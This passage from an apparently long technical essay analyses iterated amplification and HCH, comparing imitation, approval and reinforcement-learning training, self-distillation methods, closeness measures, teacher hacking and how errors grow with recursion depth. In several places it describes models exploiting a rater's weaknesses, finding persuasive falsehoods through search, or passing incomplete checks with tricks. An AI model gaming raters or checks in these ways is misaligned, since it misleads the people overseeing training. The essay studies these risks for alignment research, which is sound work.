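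If a program measures the distance, no person can be persuaded, and the method becomes ordinary imitation again. Comparing the answers' meaning with a language model gives a richer signal than comparing them word by word, but the comparing model may have weaknesses that the trained model could learn to exploit.

Even with perfectly honest ratings, the repair has two drawbacks. It loses the main benefit of approval, since the better answer about the router now scores badly for differing from the human's. It also recovers only part of HCH when the human is inconsistent. If the human sometimes writes "yes" and sometimes "no", always giving the more common answer gets the highest average closeness rating.

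### The dispute over whether imitation and reinforcement learning share a limit

Imitation and approval are harder to separate if the human also searches for highly rated answers. William Saunders, posting as William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, compared two ways of updating a model:

1. In the update he called imitation, the procedure starts with the model's current answer and draws other candidates at random. The amplified system rates each one, the procedure keeps the best, and the model learns to give it.
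2. In the reinforcement-learning update, the model produces an answer, the amplified system rates it, and training raises the probability of that answer in proportion to the rating.

He claimed that with perfect distillation and unlimited computation, both converge to the answer the amplified system rates highest. In the network example, both would end with the false audit.

In the comments, Wei Dai asked why imitation should involve searching for the highest-rated answer at all. If the amplified system searches only a little, perhaps because its human is being careful, a faithful imitator should reproduce the limited search and its result. Rohin Shah argued that both updates are forms of reinforcement learning. If any ordinary reward replaces the amplified system's rating, the first update becomes a known kind of random search for high reward. Shah's version of imitation would train the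 model on the amplified system's own answers to many questions.

William_S replied that he had in mind a human who may do anything, including searching every possible answer for the highest-rated one. Imitation allows this by default. Developers could tell the human to search less, but they would then have to work out which searches are safe and whether the system remains capable enough without the others.

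The two sides mostly assume different behavior from the human. If the human searches exhaustively, imitation still converges to HCH, but HCH then gives the same answers as the approval tree because the humans in it do the searching that a trained model would otherwise do. If the human writes a considered answer and stops, the two limits differ. The equivalence therefore holds for one policy that a human could follow, but not for imitation in general.

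Small searches can also add up to an exhaustive one without anyone intending it. Suppose one random candidate in a million is a persuasive falsehood. A human who draws ten fresh candidates for each answer will meet one about once in 100,000 answers, however long training lasts. But in William_S's first update, each search starts from the model's current answer, which is the best found so far. After 100,000 rounds of ten candidates, the search has covered a million candidates, and the chance that it has found such a falsehood is 63%. After a million rounds, the chance is above 99.99%. Anyone checking a training process should therefore check whether the human's instructions allow a search to continue from one round to the next, as well as how many candidates the human considers at once.

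Wei Dai suggested replacing maximisation with quantilization, which picks at random from the best few per cent of candidates instead of taking the best one. If the system picks from the top 1%, no candidate can become more than 100 times as likely as under random sampling, so the one-in-a-million falsehood has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being picked. This limits the damage from searching, but it does not produce HCH unless the human would have chosen answers that way.

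A real system may also use different training signals for different questions. William_S gives the example of a model playing an Atari game. The model learns by imitation to judge how good a move is. To do so, it asks what information about the move would be most useful, and it learns to answer that subquestion by maximising a rating. The question about the move then fails the test too, even though its own training is pure imitation, because it depends on a subquestion trained to maximise a rating. To pass, a question and every kind of subquestion it can lead to must be trained by imitation.

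### When reinforcement learning is a form of imitation

The name of a method's algorithm is not enough to determine what the method aims at. In the same discussion, Christiano said he usually had reinforcement learning in mind for the distillation step, for reasons related to the choice of a measure of closeness. He counted learning a reward from someone's behavior and then maximising it as one possible way to imitate them.

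Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give an exact version of this connection. Suppose a model's reward is the logarithm of the probability a teacher gives its output, plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are. With the right weight on the bonus, the best policy matches the teacher's distribution exactly. With the human in the network example as the teacher, the model would give the three answers 90%, 9% and 1% of the time. Without the bonus, it would always give the log answer, the most probable one.

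Reinforcement learning can aim at HCH if the reward is highest when the model copies the assisted human. A reward for pleasing the human or passing a test gives a different target.

### Training methods in use in 2025 and 2026

The same test applies to current methods for training language models, some of which look a good deal like amplification. In self-distillation, one model serves as both student and teacher, and the teacher sees extra information. Hübotter and colleagues call their version SDPO. In their programming experiments it works as follows:

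1. The model writes a program to solve a problem.
2. A computer runs the program and returns feedback, such as an error message reporting a division by zero.
3. The same model, now with the feedback in view, goes through its original attempt and gives new probabilities for each token, a word or piece of a word.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards its probabilities with it.

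If π is the model, the signal for each possible next token is

log [π(token | question, feedback, answer so far) / π(token | question, answer so far)].

It is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely, negative if it makes it less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. This has the form of imitative amplification, with "the model plus feedback" replacing "the human plus the model". Unrolling it gives a chain of models reading a computer's output, with the original model at the bottom and no human in the chain.

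A fixed point of SDPO is a model whose answers do not change when it sees the feedback. A model that answers perfectly meets this condition, but so does one that ignores the feedback and keeps making the same mistakes. To keep training from weakening the teacher in this way, Hübotter and colleagues hold it constant during each update, as in the imitation loop with a frozen target, and make it change more slowly between updates. Accuracy on a set of programming problems peaked at 36.1% when the teacher was the latest model, and training eventually diverged. Accuracy reached 49.3% when the teacher was a moving average of recent models, and 48.8% when the teacher never changed.

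A frozen teacher also changes the limit. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method called OPSD, in which the teacher sees a worked reference solution to a mathematics problem and the student sees only the problem. The student is trained to match the teacher at each step of the student's own attempt. According to the review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), the teacher stays frozen at the initial model in OPSD but evolves in SDPO. OPSD therefore has no iterated loop to unroll, and it aims at the answers the initial model would give if it could see the solution.

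The teacher can see a critique of the student's attempt instead of a solution or error message, as in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026). There, training on the model's own critiques recovered most of the improvement that better-informed critiques gave over a standard reinforcement-learning method. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026), a frozen critic writes the feedback and only the model solving the problems changes, so the critic has the fixed policy that the convergence proof requires of the human. Replacing the critic with a human would still not produce HCH, because the model would learn to answer as it does after reading the human's critique, whereas HCH requires the human to write the answer.

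Companies use such methods in products. In *Lecture 7* of a course on training language models, Lambert describes how Cursor trained its coding model, Composer 2.5. A judge checks the model's work for common bugs and inserts a hint where it finds one, and the model learns to continue as it would have with the hint. *CARE* (2026) describes a similar process for customer-service agents, with a teacher that knows how the conversation later went wrong. People may choose which errors to look for, but the model learns to copy its own answers.

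Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is further from HCH. In the common algorithm GRPO, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. A program scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training favours the answers that beat the group's average. The program replaces the human as the rater and doesn't consult the model, so there is no tree, and a single model is trained to maximise a fixed checker's score.

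GRPO often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. With this penalty, the ideal result has the same form as the mixture of imitation and rating, with the reference model in place of the human. Each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times e<sup>r/β</sup>, where β is the weight of the penalty and r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the reference model gives one correct solution 30% of the time, another correct solution 10% and wrong answers 60%. With β = 0.5, the shares become 62%, 21% and 17%. Wrong answers become less common, but the first correct solution is still three times as common as the second.

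Self-distillation can change that ratio. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, study a teacher that sees a correct solution sampled from the model. They show that this teacher favours solutions that resemble the sampled one, so an already common approach can crowd out equally correct ones. In their experiments, self-distilled models did at least as well on average as models trained by reinforcement learning, but their answers were less varied. Two methods that reward the same correct answers can therefore have different limits.

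Hübotter and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their GRPO runs. Any model that always passes the checks is then an ideal result, whatever else it does. The checks may be incomplete. In the programming experiments, training used a random half of the evaluation tests, so a program that failed only tests in the other half still earned the full reward. Training can also stop before it reaches any ideal result. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, none beats the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. In one of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, this happened in more than half of GRPO's batches within 100 steps.

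For tasks without a clear right answer, developers often use rubrics. Lambert describes systems in which a language model writes a list of weighted criteria for each question, sometimes 7 to 20, and training favours the answers that a judge scores best on the list. This is approval training with a model as the rater. If the judge never changes, in the limit the trained model gives the answer that the judge scores highest. If developers regularly replace the judge with the latest model, unrolling the training gives an approval tree with layers of judges in place of the humans.

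| Method | What takes the human's place | Limit with ideal training | Is it HCH? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPSD | The initial model with a reference solution | The initial model's answers when it can see the solution | No |
| SDPO | The current model with feedback on its attempt | A model whose answers the feedback no longer changes | No |
| GRPO on checkable tasks | A program that checks answers | Answers that pass the checks, close to a reference model if there is a penalty | No |
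| Rubric rewards | A model that scores answers against a list of criteria | The answers that the judge scores highest | No |

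## Choosing what counts as close to HCH

The proof that training reaches HCH assumes that each new model copies the assisted human exactly. This may be realistic in the first rounds, when the human's answers are short and simple. But the human and the model together can do more than the model alone, so eventually the human writes answers that no model of the same size could reproduce, and the loss can no longer reach zero. According to Wei Dai's summary of an email discussion, Christiano considered this a big problem for imitative amplification. Getting as close as possible to HCH would give poor results unless developers had a fairly sophisticated idea of what "close" means.

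A model that cannot match its target has to differ from it somewhere, and the measure of closeness determines where. Let D(M′, Amp(M)) be the distance between a candidate model M′ and the assisted human. Perfect copying gave the condition M = Amp(M). With a limited learner, the condition becomes

M = the learnable model M′ with the smallest D(M′, Amp(M)).

If an exact copy is among the learnable models, any reasonable measure of closeness selects it. Otherwise, two measures can select models that behave very differently. The human consults the selected model in the next round, so the measure affects where training ends up as well as how developers grade the result.

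### HCH<sup>P</sup> and a prediction of HCH

When Christiano defined HCH, he also defined a version for an imperfect predictor P, such as a neural network. HCH<sup>P</sup> is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCH<sup>P</sup>. The human consults P's guesses instead of perfect copies, and each guess is about a human who has read other guesses. Training with a limited learner approaches HCH<sup>P</sup>, since in each round the model learns to predict a human who consults an imperfect model.

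One could instead ask P directly what HCH would answer. Christiano stresses that this is different from HCH<sup>P</sup>, which will generally make worse predictions. The earlier example, in which the human gives the machine's probability a weight of 40%, shows why. The human answers yes with probability 0.36 + 0.4p after hearing p, so HCH answers yes 60% of the time. Suppose P always guesses 6 percentage points too low. Its direct prediction of HCH is then 54%. For HCH<sup>P</sup>, the low guess also lowers the human's answer, so p = 0.36 + 0.4p − 0.06, which gives 50%, an error of 10 points instead of 6.

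HCH<sup>P</sup> is nevertheless easier to build, since nobody can collect HCH's answers.

Christiano defines two variants of HCH in the same way. In max-HCH, a learner maximises the evaluation of a human who consults max-HCH. In the market version, a prediction market forecasts what a human who consults that market will say. HCH can't be more capable than the predictor inside it, and the same limit applies to max-HCH and its learner and to the market version and its market. Christiano guessed that max-HCH could probably match its learner's abilities, but that HCH and the market version probably could not match the abilities of their predictor and market.

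### The block-stacking robot

In the Arbital post *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a robot that learns to stack blocks by copying a person. The person stacks them in about 3 seconds in 95% of trials, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, which is longer than the person ever takes, but it can reproduce the person's collapse almost exactly.

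Most people would want the robot to stack slowly. To see what the usual measures favor, let H(x) be the person's probability of outcome x and R(x) the robot's. One measure is the chance that both do the same thing on a given trial. Another is the overlap between the two distributions, which adds up the smaller of H(x) and R(x) over all outcomes. A third is the KL divergence of the robot from the person,

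D(R‖H) = Σ R(x) ln(R(x)/H(x)),

in units called nats. If the robot always fails, this is ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats. If it ever stacks slowly, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite.

| | Always fails | Fails 5%, stacks slowly 95% | Always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a match on one trial | 5% | 0.25% | 0% |
| Overlap | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Robot from person, D(R‖H) | 3.0 nats | infinite | infinite |
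| Person from robot, D(H‖R) | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Finished stacks | 0% | 95% | 100% |

The failing robot ranks first or ties for first on every measure except the number of finished stacks. Christiano notes that it is also the hardest to tell apart from the person. A perfect judge sees one trial, which is equally likely to come from the robot or the person. The judge identifies the source 97.5% of the time if the robot always fails, and every time if it always stacks slowly.

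Removing the infinities does not help. If the person stacks slowly once in a million trials, D(R‖H) is finite for all three robots, but it is smallest for a robot that fails and stacks slowly in the same proportions as the person, which means it fails 50,000 times for every stack it finishes.

Written answers can have the same problem. Suppose the assisted human answers a hard question about a company's servers with a twenty-page analysis 95% of the time, and otherwise writes "I could not determine this". The model cannot produce the analysis. It could write a useful one-page version, but the human never writes one. A model trained to minimise its divergence from the human always replies "I could not determine this". In the next round, a human who receives this reports that the security of the whole network is undetermined too. The model can copy that report perfectly, so its loss on the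 larger question is zero, even though HCH would usually have answered that question in full.

### What the candidate measures reward

Exact matching and the two divergences depend only on probabilities, so they don't capture that a slow stack is more like a fast stack than a collapsed pile is.

The two directions of the divergence still lead to different behavior. Suppose the human recommends "reset the router" half of the time and "patch the server" the other half, and a very limited model has to choose the verb and the noun independently. Minimising D(human‖model), the forward divergence, gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25%. Half of the model's answers are then "patch the router" or "reset the server", which the human never recommends. Minimising D(model‖human), the reverse divergence, makes the model always give the same one of the human's two recommendations. The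 minimum is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, in both cases, so we can't tell from the value alone which kind of error the model makes.

*Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) describes the forward direction as mode-covering and the reverse as mode-seeking. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is a compromise that compares each distribution with the average of the two. In the robot example, it still rates always failing (0.59 nats) as closer than always stacking slowly (0.69 nats).

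Mode-seeking can be difficult when the teacher has many acceptable answers. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) reports a toy experiment in which the teacher had five high-probability tokens and the student could sample only from its own top ten. Rewards based on the reverse divergence gave an unstable learning signal when the teacher's probability was widely spread.

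The reverse direction has a safety advantage because it penalises answers that the human would hardly ever give, but a model with a small reverse divergence could still give them far more often than the human does. If the human gives a harmful answer once in a million times, a model with a reverse divergence of 0.1 nats could give it about 1.2% of the time. A model with a forward divergence of 0.1 nats could give it 9.5% of the time.

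Human ratings of similarity can give partial credit for near misses. Suppose a rater compares the robot's trial with one of the person's trials, and scores an identical outcome 10, a slow stack against a fast one 8, and a stack of either kind against a collapse 1. Always stacking slowly earns 7.65 on average, and always failing earns 1.45. However, the result now depends on the rater's judgement, which a persuasive answer can distort.

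Rewarding the outcome alone also favors the slow robot. It would equally favor a robot that glued the blocks together or pushed the person out of the way to reach them.

| Measure | What it rewards when a perfect copy is impossible | Robot it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The human's most common answer among those the model can give | Always fails |
| D(model‖human) | Keeping to answers that the human gives | Always fails |
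| D(human‖model) | Giving some probability to everything that the human does | None, or always fails if every outcome keeps a small minimum probability |
| Rating of similarity | Whatever the rater considers a near miss | Stacks slowly |
| Quality of outcome | Success by any means | Stacks slowly |

Christiano thinks imitation is attractive mainly because a copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do". The block-stacking example conflicts with this guarantee because the desired behavior is something the person never does. Christiano concludes that developers do not have the guarantee and should not want it, and that the sensible response is to maximise either the outcome or a rater's similarity score.

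### Objections to imitating long answers

Christiano has given three further reasons to doubt pure imitation when there are many possible answers. One is that imitating an expert exactly is generally harder than doing the expert's task. A robot can pick up a glass in many ways, but only one reproduces a particular person's movements.

The second is that an approximate copy may lose the property that made the original useful. For example, a hand that follows the expert's path to within a centimetre may still miss the glass. Christiano expects this to be normal in amplification, where the model never has enough capacity to copy the human working with the model.

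The third concerns models that write an answer one piece at a time. Such a model must work out what comes next given what it has written so far, which can be harder than producing a whole answer. Suppose the human's answer is the product of two large primes, followed by the primes themselves. Anyone can write this by choosing the primes first. But a model that remembers only the text it has written has to write a number and then factor it, which may be far beyond its abilities.

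Wei Dai replied that the amplified human could simplify the answers, as a teacher does for a child. The human could make them gradually harder, make them easier again when the model stops learning, and then try another way of teaching. Wei Dai reported receiving no answer on this point.

In the block-stacking example, simplifying works well. If the person stacks the blocks slowly in a share s of trials and still fails in 5%, the robot with the smallest reverse divergence succeeds in a share s/(s + 0.05) of its own trials. If s is only 5%, the robot succeeds half the time. If the person always works slowly, the robot can copy the person exactly and succeed 95% of the time.

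Christiano had proposed a more formal version in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. A human, Hugh, and an AI, Arthur, both attempt a task, and a second AI, Eva, guesses who produced each result. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, and Hugh tries to pass for Arthur while always completing the task. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano describes a video game in which only the human can collect a certain star. Eva learns that whoever collects the star is human, so Arthur wastes its effort on the star and scores badly. If Hugh stops collecting stars, Eva has to find another difference, and Arthur can learn the rest of the game.

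The method can teach only what both players can do in an indistinguishable way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur learns no way of moving. Simplifying also changes the limit to HCH for a human who gives simpler answers. If the human keeps adjusting to the model, the human's policy does not stay fixed, which the convergence proof requires it to do.

Experiments with language models support the idea that an easier teacher can be better. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that models with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long worked solutions or from larger teachers. Mixing long solutions with short ones, or the work of large teachers with that of smaller ones, gave better results than using either alone. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that as the teacher gets larger, the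 error of a student of a given size first falls and then rises. In its review of earlier work, *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) reports that even a small amount of long training data can sharply reduce a small student's performance. These experiments used fixed teachers and mostly one round of training, so they do not test a human who adapts over many rounds.

Hubinger responds to a different complaint, that imitation gives every question the same importance. Developers can select the most useful questions for training or give them more weight in the loss, and a perfect imitator remains the best possible model. If the model is imperfect, the weights determine which questions it gets wrong. Suppose a model can learn either the routine 99% of questions or the critical 1%, but not both. With equal weights, it learns the routine ones. If each critical question gets 200 times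 the weight, it learns the critical ones instead. But no weighting of questions would help the robot, because its problem is choosing a substitute within a single task.

Christiano's preferred remedy is to add reinforcement learning, which rewards a useful answer even if the human would never write it. The size of the reward matters. Suppose training combines a reward for finished stacks with a penalty for diverging from the person. If the person stacks slowly once in a million trials, the robot finishes half its stacks only when the reward multiplies the odds of success by 50,000. A reward that large also multiplies the odds of any other rare action that earns it, such as a trick that makes an unfinished pile look complete.

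Wei Dai argued that the overseer can search for good answers more safely than reinforcement learning can, because the overseer knows the particular situation and can decide how widely to search. Christiano agreed that limiting how far the model drifts from an attempted imitation might help. But he thought developers have to fix the overseer's weaknesses with either method, because the humans inside an amplified system also search for good answers.

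### Training on the student's own attempts

In ordinary distillation, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote, so an early mistake can lead it into a situation that never appeared in training. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the training text. The teacher assigns a probability to each token, and training lowers the reverse divergence between student and teacher at that token.

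Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from an AI company, tested this on mathematics. The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 examples written by a stronger model, which brought it to 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition problems. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts. The researchers estimated that ordinary distillation would need about 2 million prompts to reach the same score. They also estimated that on-policy distillation used 9 to 30 times less computation, depending on whether one counts the computation needed to generate the teacher's examples.

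Although the post compares costs as though the teacher were the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B, the experiment used Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the student's own size, because it worked slightly better. The result is therefore good evidence for training on the student's own attempts, but does not show that a small model can match a much more capable teacher.

Thinking Machines calls the reverse divergence "unhackable", since a low value always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behavior. This guarantee applies only if the student can reach a low value. The lowest divergence the block-stacking robot can reach is 3 nats, and it does so only by always failing.

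In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared teachers for a student with 1.5 billion parameters. Training with a teacher of the same size, made by giving that student further reinforcement learning, closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher. Training with a slightly stronger teacher with 7 billion parameters produced no improvement. The share of likely next tokens that student and teacher had in common rose from about 72% to 91% in the successful runs, but stayed flat with the 7-billion-parameter teacher.

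They also tried training in the reverse direction, with the improved 1.5-billion-parameter model as the student and the 7-billion-parameter model as its teacher. The teacher scored higher on mathematics tests, but moving the student's token probabilities closer to the teacher's made the student less capable, returning it to roughly its level before reinforcement learning.

Researchers disagree about what makes a teacher suitable. The most capable teacher also failed in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which reports that success depends on whether the teacher gives higher probability to the tokens in the student's correct attempts than to those in its incorrect ones. But Li and colleagues compared two teachers that distinguished correct from incorrect attempts about equally well, and only one of them helped. The two papers measured this ability differently, which may explain some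 of the disagreement.

Long answers are a further difficulty. Li and colleagues had the teacher take over from the student partway through a solution. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens the advantage was 2 points. So the teacher's advice may be least reliable late in a long answer, after the student's mistakes have made the text unfamiliar.

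To use this method in amplification, the assisted human would have to give a probability for each token in the model's drafts, which no person can do reliably. Developers would instead have to use a model that imitates the human.

### Getting closer to an imperfect teacher

The assisted human is an imperfect stand-in for HCH whenever the model they consult makes mistakes, so a student model can imitate the assisted human more closely without getting closer to HCH.

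Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, prove this for a simple type of neural network. A true function t<sub>0</sub> depends on a factor that the teacher t cannot represent, and the student s learns from t. They compare two errors:

E<sub>ts</sub> = ½ E[(t − s)²] and E<sub>t₀s</sub> = ½ E[(t<sub>0</sub> − s)²].

Strengthening the missing factor raises the student's error against the true function but doesn't change its training or its error against the teacher. In amplification, HCH corresponds to t<sub>0</sub>, Amp(M) to t and the next model to s. The training loss measures only the distance between s and t. If that distance stays large, the student may be too small, and a larger model could help. If the distance is small but the answers are still wrong, the error comes from the teacher, and a larger student would only copy the teacher more closely.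 Unlike this fixed teacher, the amplified human can improve from round to round, so later training may supply what was missing.

In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), the student network's agreement with the teacher's correct answers rose about 2.4-fold as the student grew from a tenth of its full width to full width. Its agreement with the teacher's mistakes rose much faster.

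A student can even move away from the truth while moving towards its teacher. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, using three language models. They treated one model, the oracle, as the truth. They trained a teacher on the oracle's answers and a student on the teacher's, then measured the student's distance from the teacher and from the oracle. In one experiment the models summarised news articles, with T5-large as the teacher and the smaller T5-base as the student.

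When the student trained on a fixed set of teacher answers for up to 50 passes, its distance from the teacher kept falling, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. Tiapkin and colleagues call this teacher hacking. It did not occur when the teacher or the student wrote new answers for each pass, and one to three passes over the fixed set did little harm.

The variety of questions mattered too. When the same number of answers came from only a fifth of the prompts, with five answers to each, the training loss and the distance from the teacher hardly changed, but the student ended up farther from the oracle. In amplification, human answers are expensive, so developers have a reason to reuse them and to collect many on a narrow set of questions. Either choice could move the model away from HCH without showing up in the loss.

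Tiapkin and colleagues could detect the problem directly because they had the oracle's answers. Developers have HCH's answers only where they can work them out independently, as in the permutation problem, or where a question is small enough for real people to fill every place in the tree.

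## Estimating errors on the training distribution

A model can copy the assisted human almost perfectly and still be far from HCH. The human builds each answer on the model's earlier answers, so mistakes in easy answers turn into mistakes in harder ones. A short calculation gives an upper limit on how much these mistakes grow, and experiments since 2018 help show when that limit is realistic.

### How errors grow with depth

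Let ε be the chance that the trained model's answer to a question differs from that of Amp(M), the assisted human it learns to imitate. Let e(d) be the chance that the model's answer to a question of depth d differs from HCH's. Both are averages over questions like those in training.

The human answers a question of depth 0 without help, so only the copying can go wrong, and e(0) is at most ε. For a deeper question, suppose that the human asks k subquestions. The model may fail to copy the human's answer, which has a chance of ε. Or the human may have received a wrong subanswer, which has a chance of at most k times e(d−1). Together,

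e(d) ≤ ε + k·e(d−1).

Applying this rule to each level in turn gives

e(d) ≤ ε(1 + k + k² + … + k<sup>d</sup>) = ε(k<sup>d+1</sup> − 1)/(k − 1).

The sum in brackets is the number of people in HCH's tree, so the bound is the copying error times the size of the tree.

| Subquestions (k) | Depth | People in the tree | Bound if ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 31 | 3.1% |
| 3 | 5 | 364 | 36% |
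| 10 | 2 | 111 | 11% |
| 3 | 10 | 88,573 | None (over 100%) |

The first row describes the hardest permutation questions, those about the 32nd to 63rd powers. In the second row, a model that copies 999 answers in 1,000 correctly might disagree with HCH on more than a third of questions. If the 364 possible mistakes were independent and any one of them made the final answer wrong, the chance of a wrong answer would be 30.5%, which is not much lower than the bound.

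The trained model does not run this tree when it answers a question, but it learned from answers that already contained the mistakes.

To keep the error in the second row below 1%, developers would need a copying error of about 1 in 36,000. To confirm a rate that low by sampling, with 95% confidence, they would have to compare about 109,000 of the model's answers with the assisted human's and find no departures.

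### What the bound assumes

The calculation gives every depth the same copying error. If ε<sub>j</sub> is the error at depth j, the bound becomes

e(d) ≤ ε<sub>d</sub> + k·ε<sub>d−1</sub> + … + k<sup>d</sup>·ε<sub>0</sub>.

With three subquestions and a depth of 5, the bound counts the error on the easiest questions 243 times and the error on the hardest once. Suppose the copying error is 0.01% at depth 0 and doubles at each level, reaching 0.32% at depth 5. The average over the six levels is about 0.1%, but the bound is 6.7%, compared with 36% if the error were 0.1% at every depth. Developers therefore need a separate error estimate for each depth, and gain most from extra training on the simplest questions. The estimates must also come from the subquestions that people actually ask, which may differ from the training questions of the same depth.

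A second assumption is that any wrong subanswer makes the final answer wrong. This is true of permutations, where no two numbers map to the same number, so a wrong intermediate number always leads to a wrong final one. It is less true of most human judgement. Someone who reads three reports on a proposed railway may make the same recommendation even if one of the cost estimates is wrong.

Let s be the chance that the human's answer changes when a subanswer is wrong. Then

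e(d) ≤ ε + s·k·e(d−1).

How fast the bound grows with depth depends on whether sk is above or below 1. With three subquestions and a depth of 5, the bound is 364ε if s is 1, about 21ε if s is one half, and 6ε if s is one third. If s is one fifth, the bound never exceeds 2.5ε at any depth. In general, when sk is below 1, the bound approaches ε/(1 − sk) as depth increases.

A similar rule applies to questions without a finite depth. Suppose that changing the model's answers by some amount changes the assisted human's answers by at most q times as much, with q below 1. If each round of copying adds an error of at most ε, the model's distance from HCH eventually falls to ε/(1 − q) or less. In the earlier example, the human gave the machine's probability a weight of 40%, so q is 0.4. A predictor that always guessed 6 percentage points too low ended up exactly at this limit, 6/(1 − 0.4) = 10 points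 from HCH.

Developers can estimate s by planting wrong subanswers and counting how often the human's final answer changes. The planted mistakes should resemble the model's own, because a person may notice an absurd number but accept a plausible one.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues were the first to measure how accuracy changes with depth. For each of their five tasks, the table shows how often they called the hand-written algorithm that stood in for the human.

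| Task | Question | Calls to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k applications of a permutation? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions that refer to one another? | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which root does a given point belong to, in a collection of trees with 64 points? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another in a network with 64 points and 128 one-way links? | 24,000 |
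| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all six-bit strings that match a pattern? | 10,000 |

Training began with problems of size 8. Whenever the model predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly, the researchers increased the size, up to 64. For comparison, they trained a similar model directly on correct answers. The amplified model learned all five tasks, at most somewhat more slowly than the comparison model.

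The comparison model needed tens of millions of labelled examples, whereas amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the algorithm because the second model imitated it. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question. Generating each training answer took 3 to 10 calls to each model, and the researchers trained on each answer about ten times before discarding it, so generation and training took about equally long.

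For permutations, they also recorded accuracy separately at each depth. The model was always less accurate than the amplified system it was copying, and this gap corresponds to ε in the recurrence. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at depth d+1 than the model was at depth d, because it needed several correct subanswers at once. This corresponds to k·e(d−1). Accuracy therefore fell a little at each level, as the recurrence predicts. Since one wrong subanswer always makes the final answer to a permutation question wrong, the success of the training suggests that the copying error became very small. For the bound to guarantee 95% accuracy on the highest powers, ε would have to be at most 0.16%.

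The experiments provide little evidence about how people would perform, because the algorithm never made mistakes. The researchers chose tasks they already knew how to divide, so the results also don't show whether a model could learn the messier divisions people would make. The researchers also chose the training questions so that every subquestion would come up reasonably often, and the answers were short enough for a program to check exactly.

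Using a flawless algorithm also made HCH's answers correct, so the researchers could measure closeness to HCH by accuracy. With a real person in the tree, HCH's answers include that person's mistakes, so a model might score better on a test by moving away from HCH.

The second model would also be harder to train on a real person. If it imitates the person incorrectly in a fraction η of answers, the copying error in the recurrence becomes ε + η. With three subquestions, a depth of 5, and ε and η both at 0.1%, including η doubles the bound from 36% to 73%.

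### Recursion in current language models

Some newer systems run a tree of model calls to answer a question, without training on the results. They can show whether greater depth helps or harms, but not what happens when a model learns from the tree's answers. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a design in which a program holds a very long text that the model does not read directly. The model writes code to inspect the text, cut it up and pass the pieces to other model calls. Those calls answer by themselves if the maximum depth is 1, but can divide their pieces further if it is greater.

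Zhang and colleagues tested maximum depths from 0 to 3 on four tasks, including answering questions about a large code base and combining facts from a thousand documents. The table gives the average of the four scores, each out of 100.

| Maximum depth | GPT-5, with GPT-5-mini for the calls below it | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 43 |
| 1 | 67 | 43 |
| 2 | 70 | 42 |
| 3 | 71 | 41 |

GPT-5 benefited from depth, most of all on a task that required comparing pairs of entries throughout a text, where its score rose from 44 to 76. When the maximum depth increased from 1 to 2, Qwen3-Coder's score rose from 45 to 68 on combining documents but fell from 48 to 26 on a task that required counting labelled entries. Zhang and colleagues attribute its worse average at greater depths to faulty code. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors, and so did the calls below it when they also wrote code.

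People divide a task to make the pieces easier, which lowers the error on each piece. The recurrence holds ε constant, so on its own it implies that both models get worse with depth. Depth helps if the error per piece falls faster than the number of pieces grows. The error seems to have fallen fast enough for GPT-5 on most of these tasks, but not for Qwen3-Coder on some of them.

A reproduction, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), reports that accuracy fell and responses took longer at depth 2. In a task that required finding a number hidden in a long text, one model stopped searching and answered with the "magic numbers" of nuclear physics from its training. DeepSeek v3.2 spent more than twelve minutes on one question while producing fewer than 12,000 tokens. These models seem to have lost track of the original question as the number of calls grew, a kind of failure that a fixed ε does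 not account for.

The value of s may also depend on how much the caller sees. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model that calls itself receives only the final answer, and the system discards the reasoning behind it. Simple HCH works the same way. This keeps each call short, but a caller who cannot see the reasoning has fewer ways to notice a mistake, so s is likely to be higher.

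### Errors that carry over between rounds

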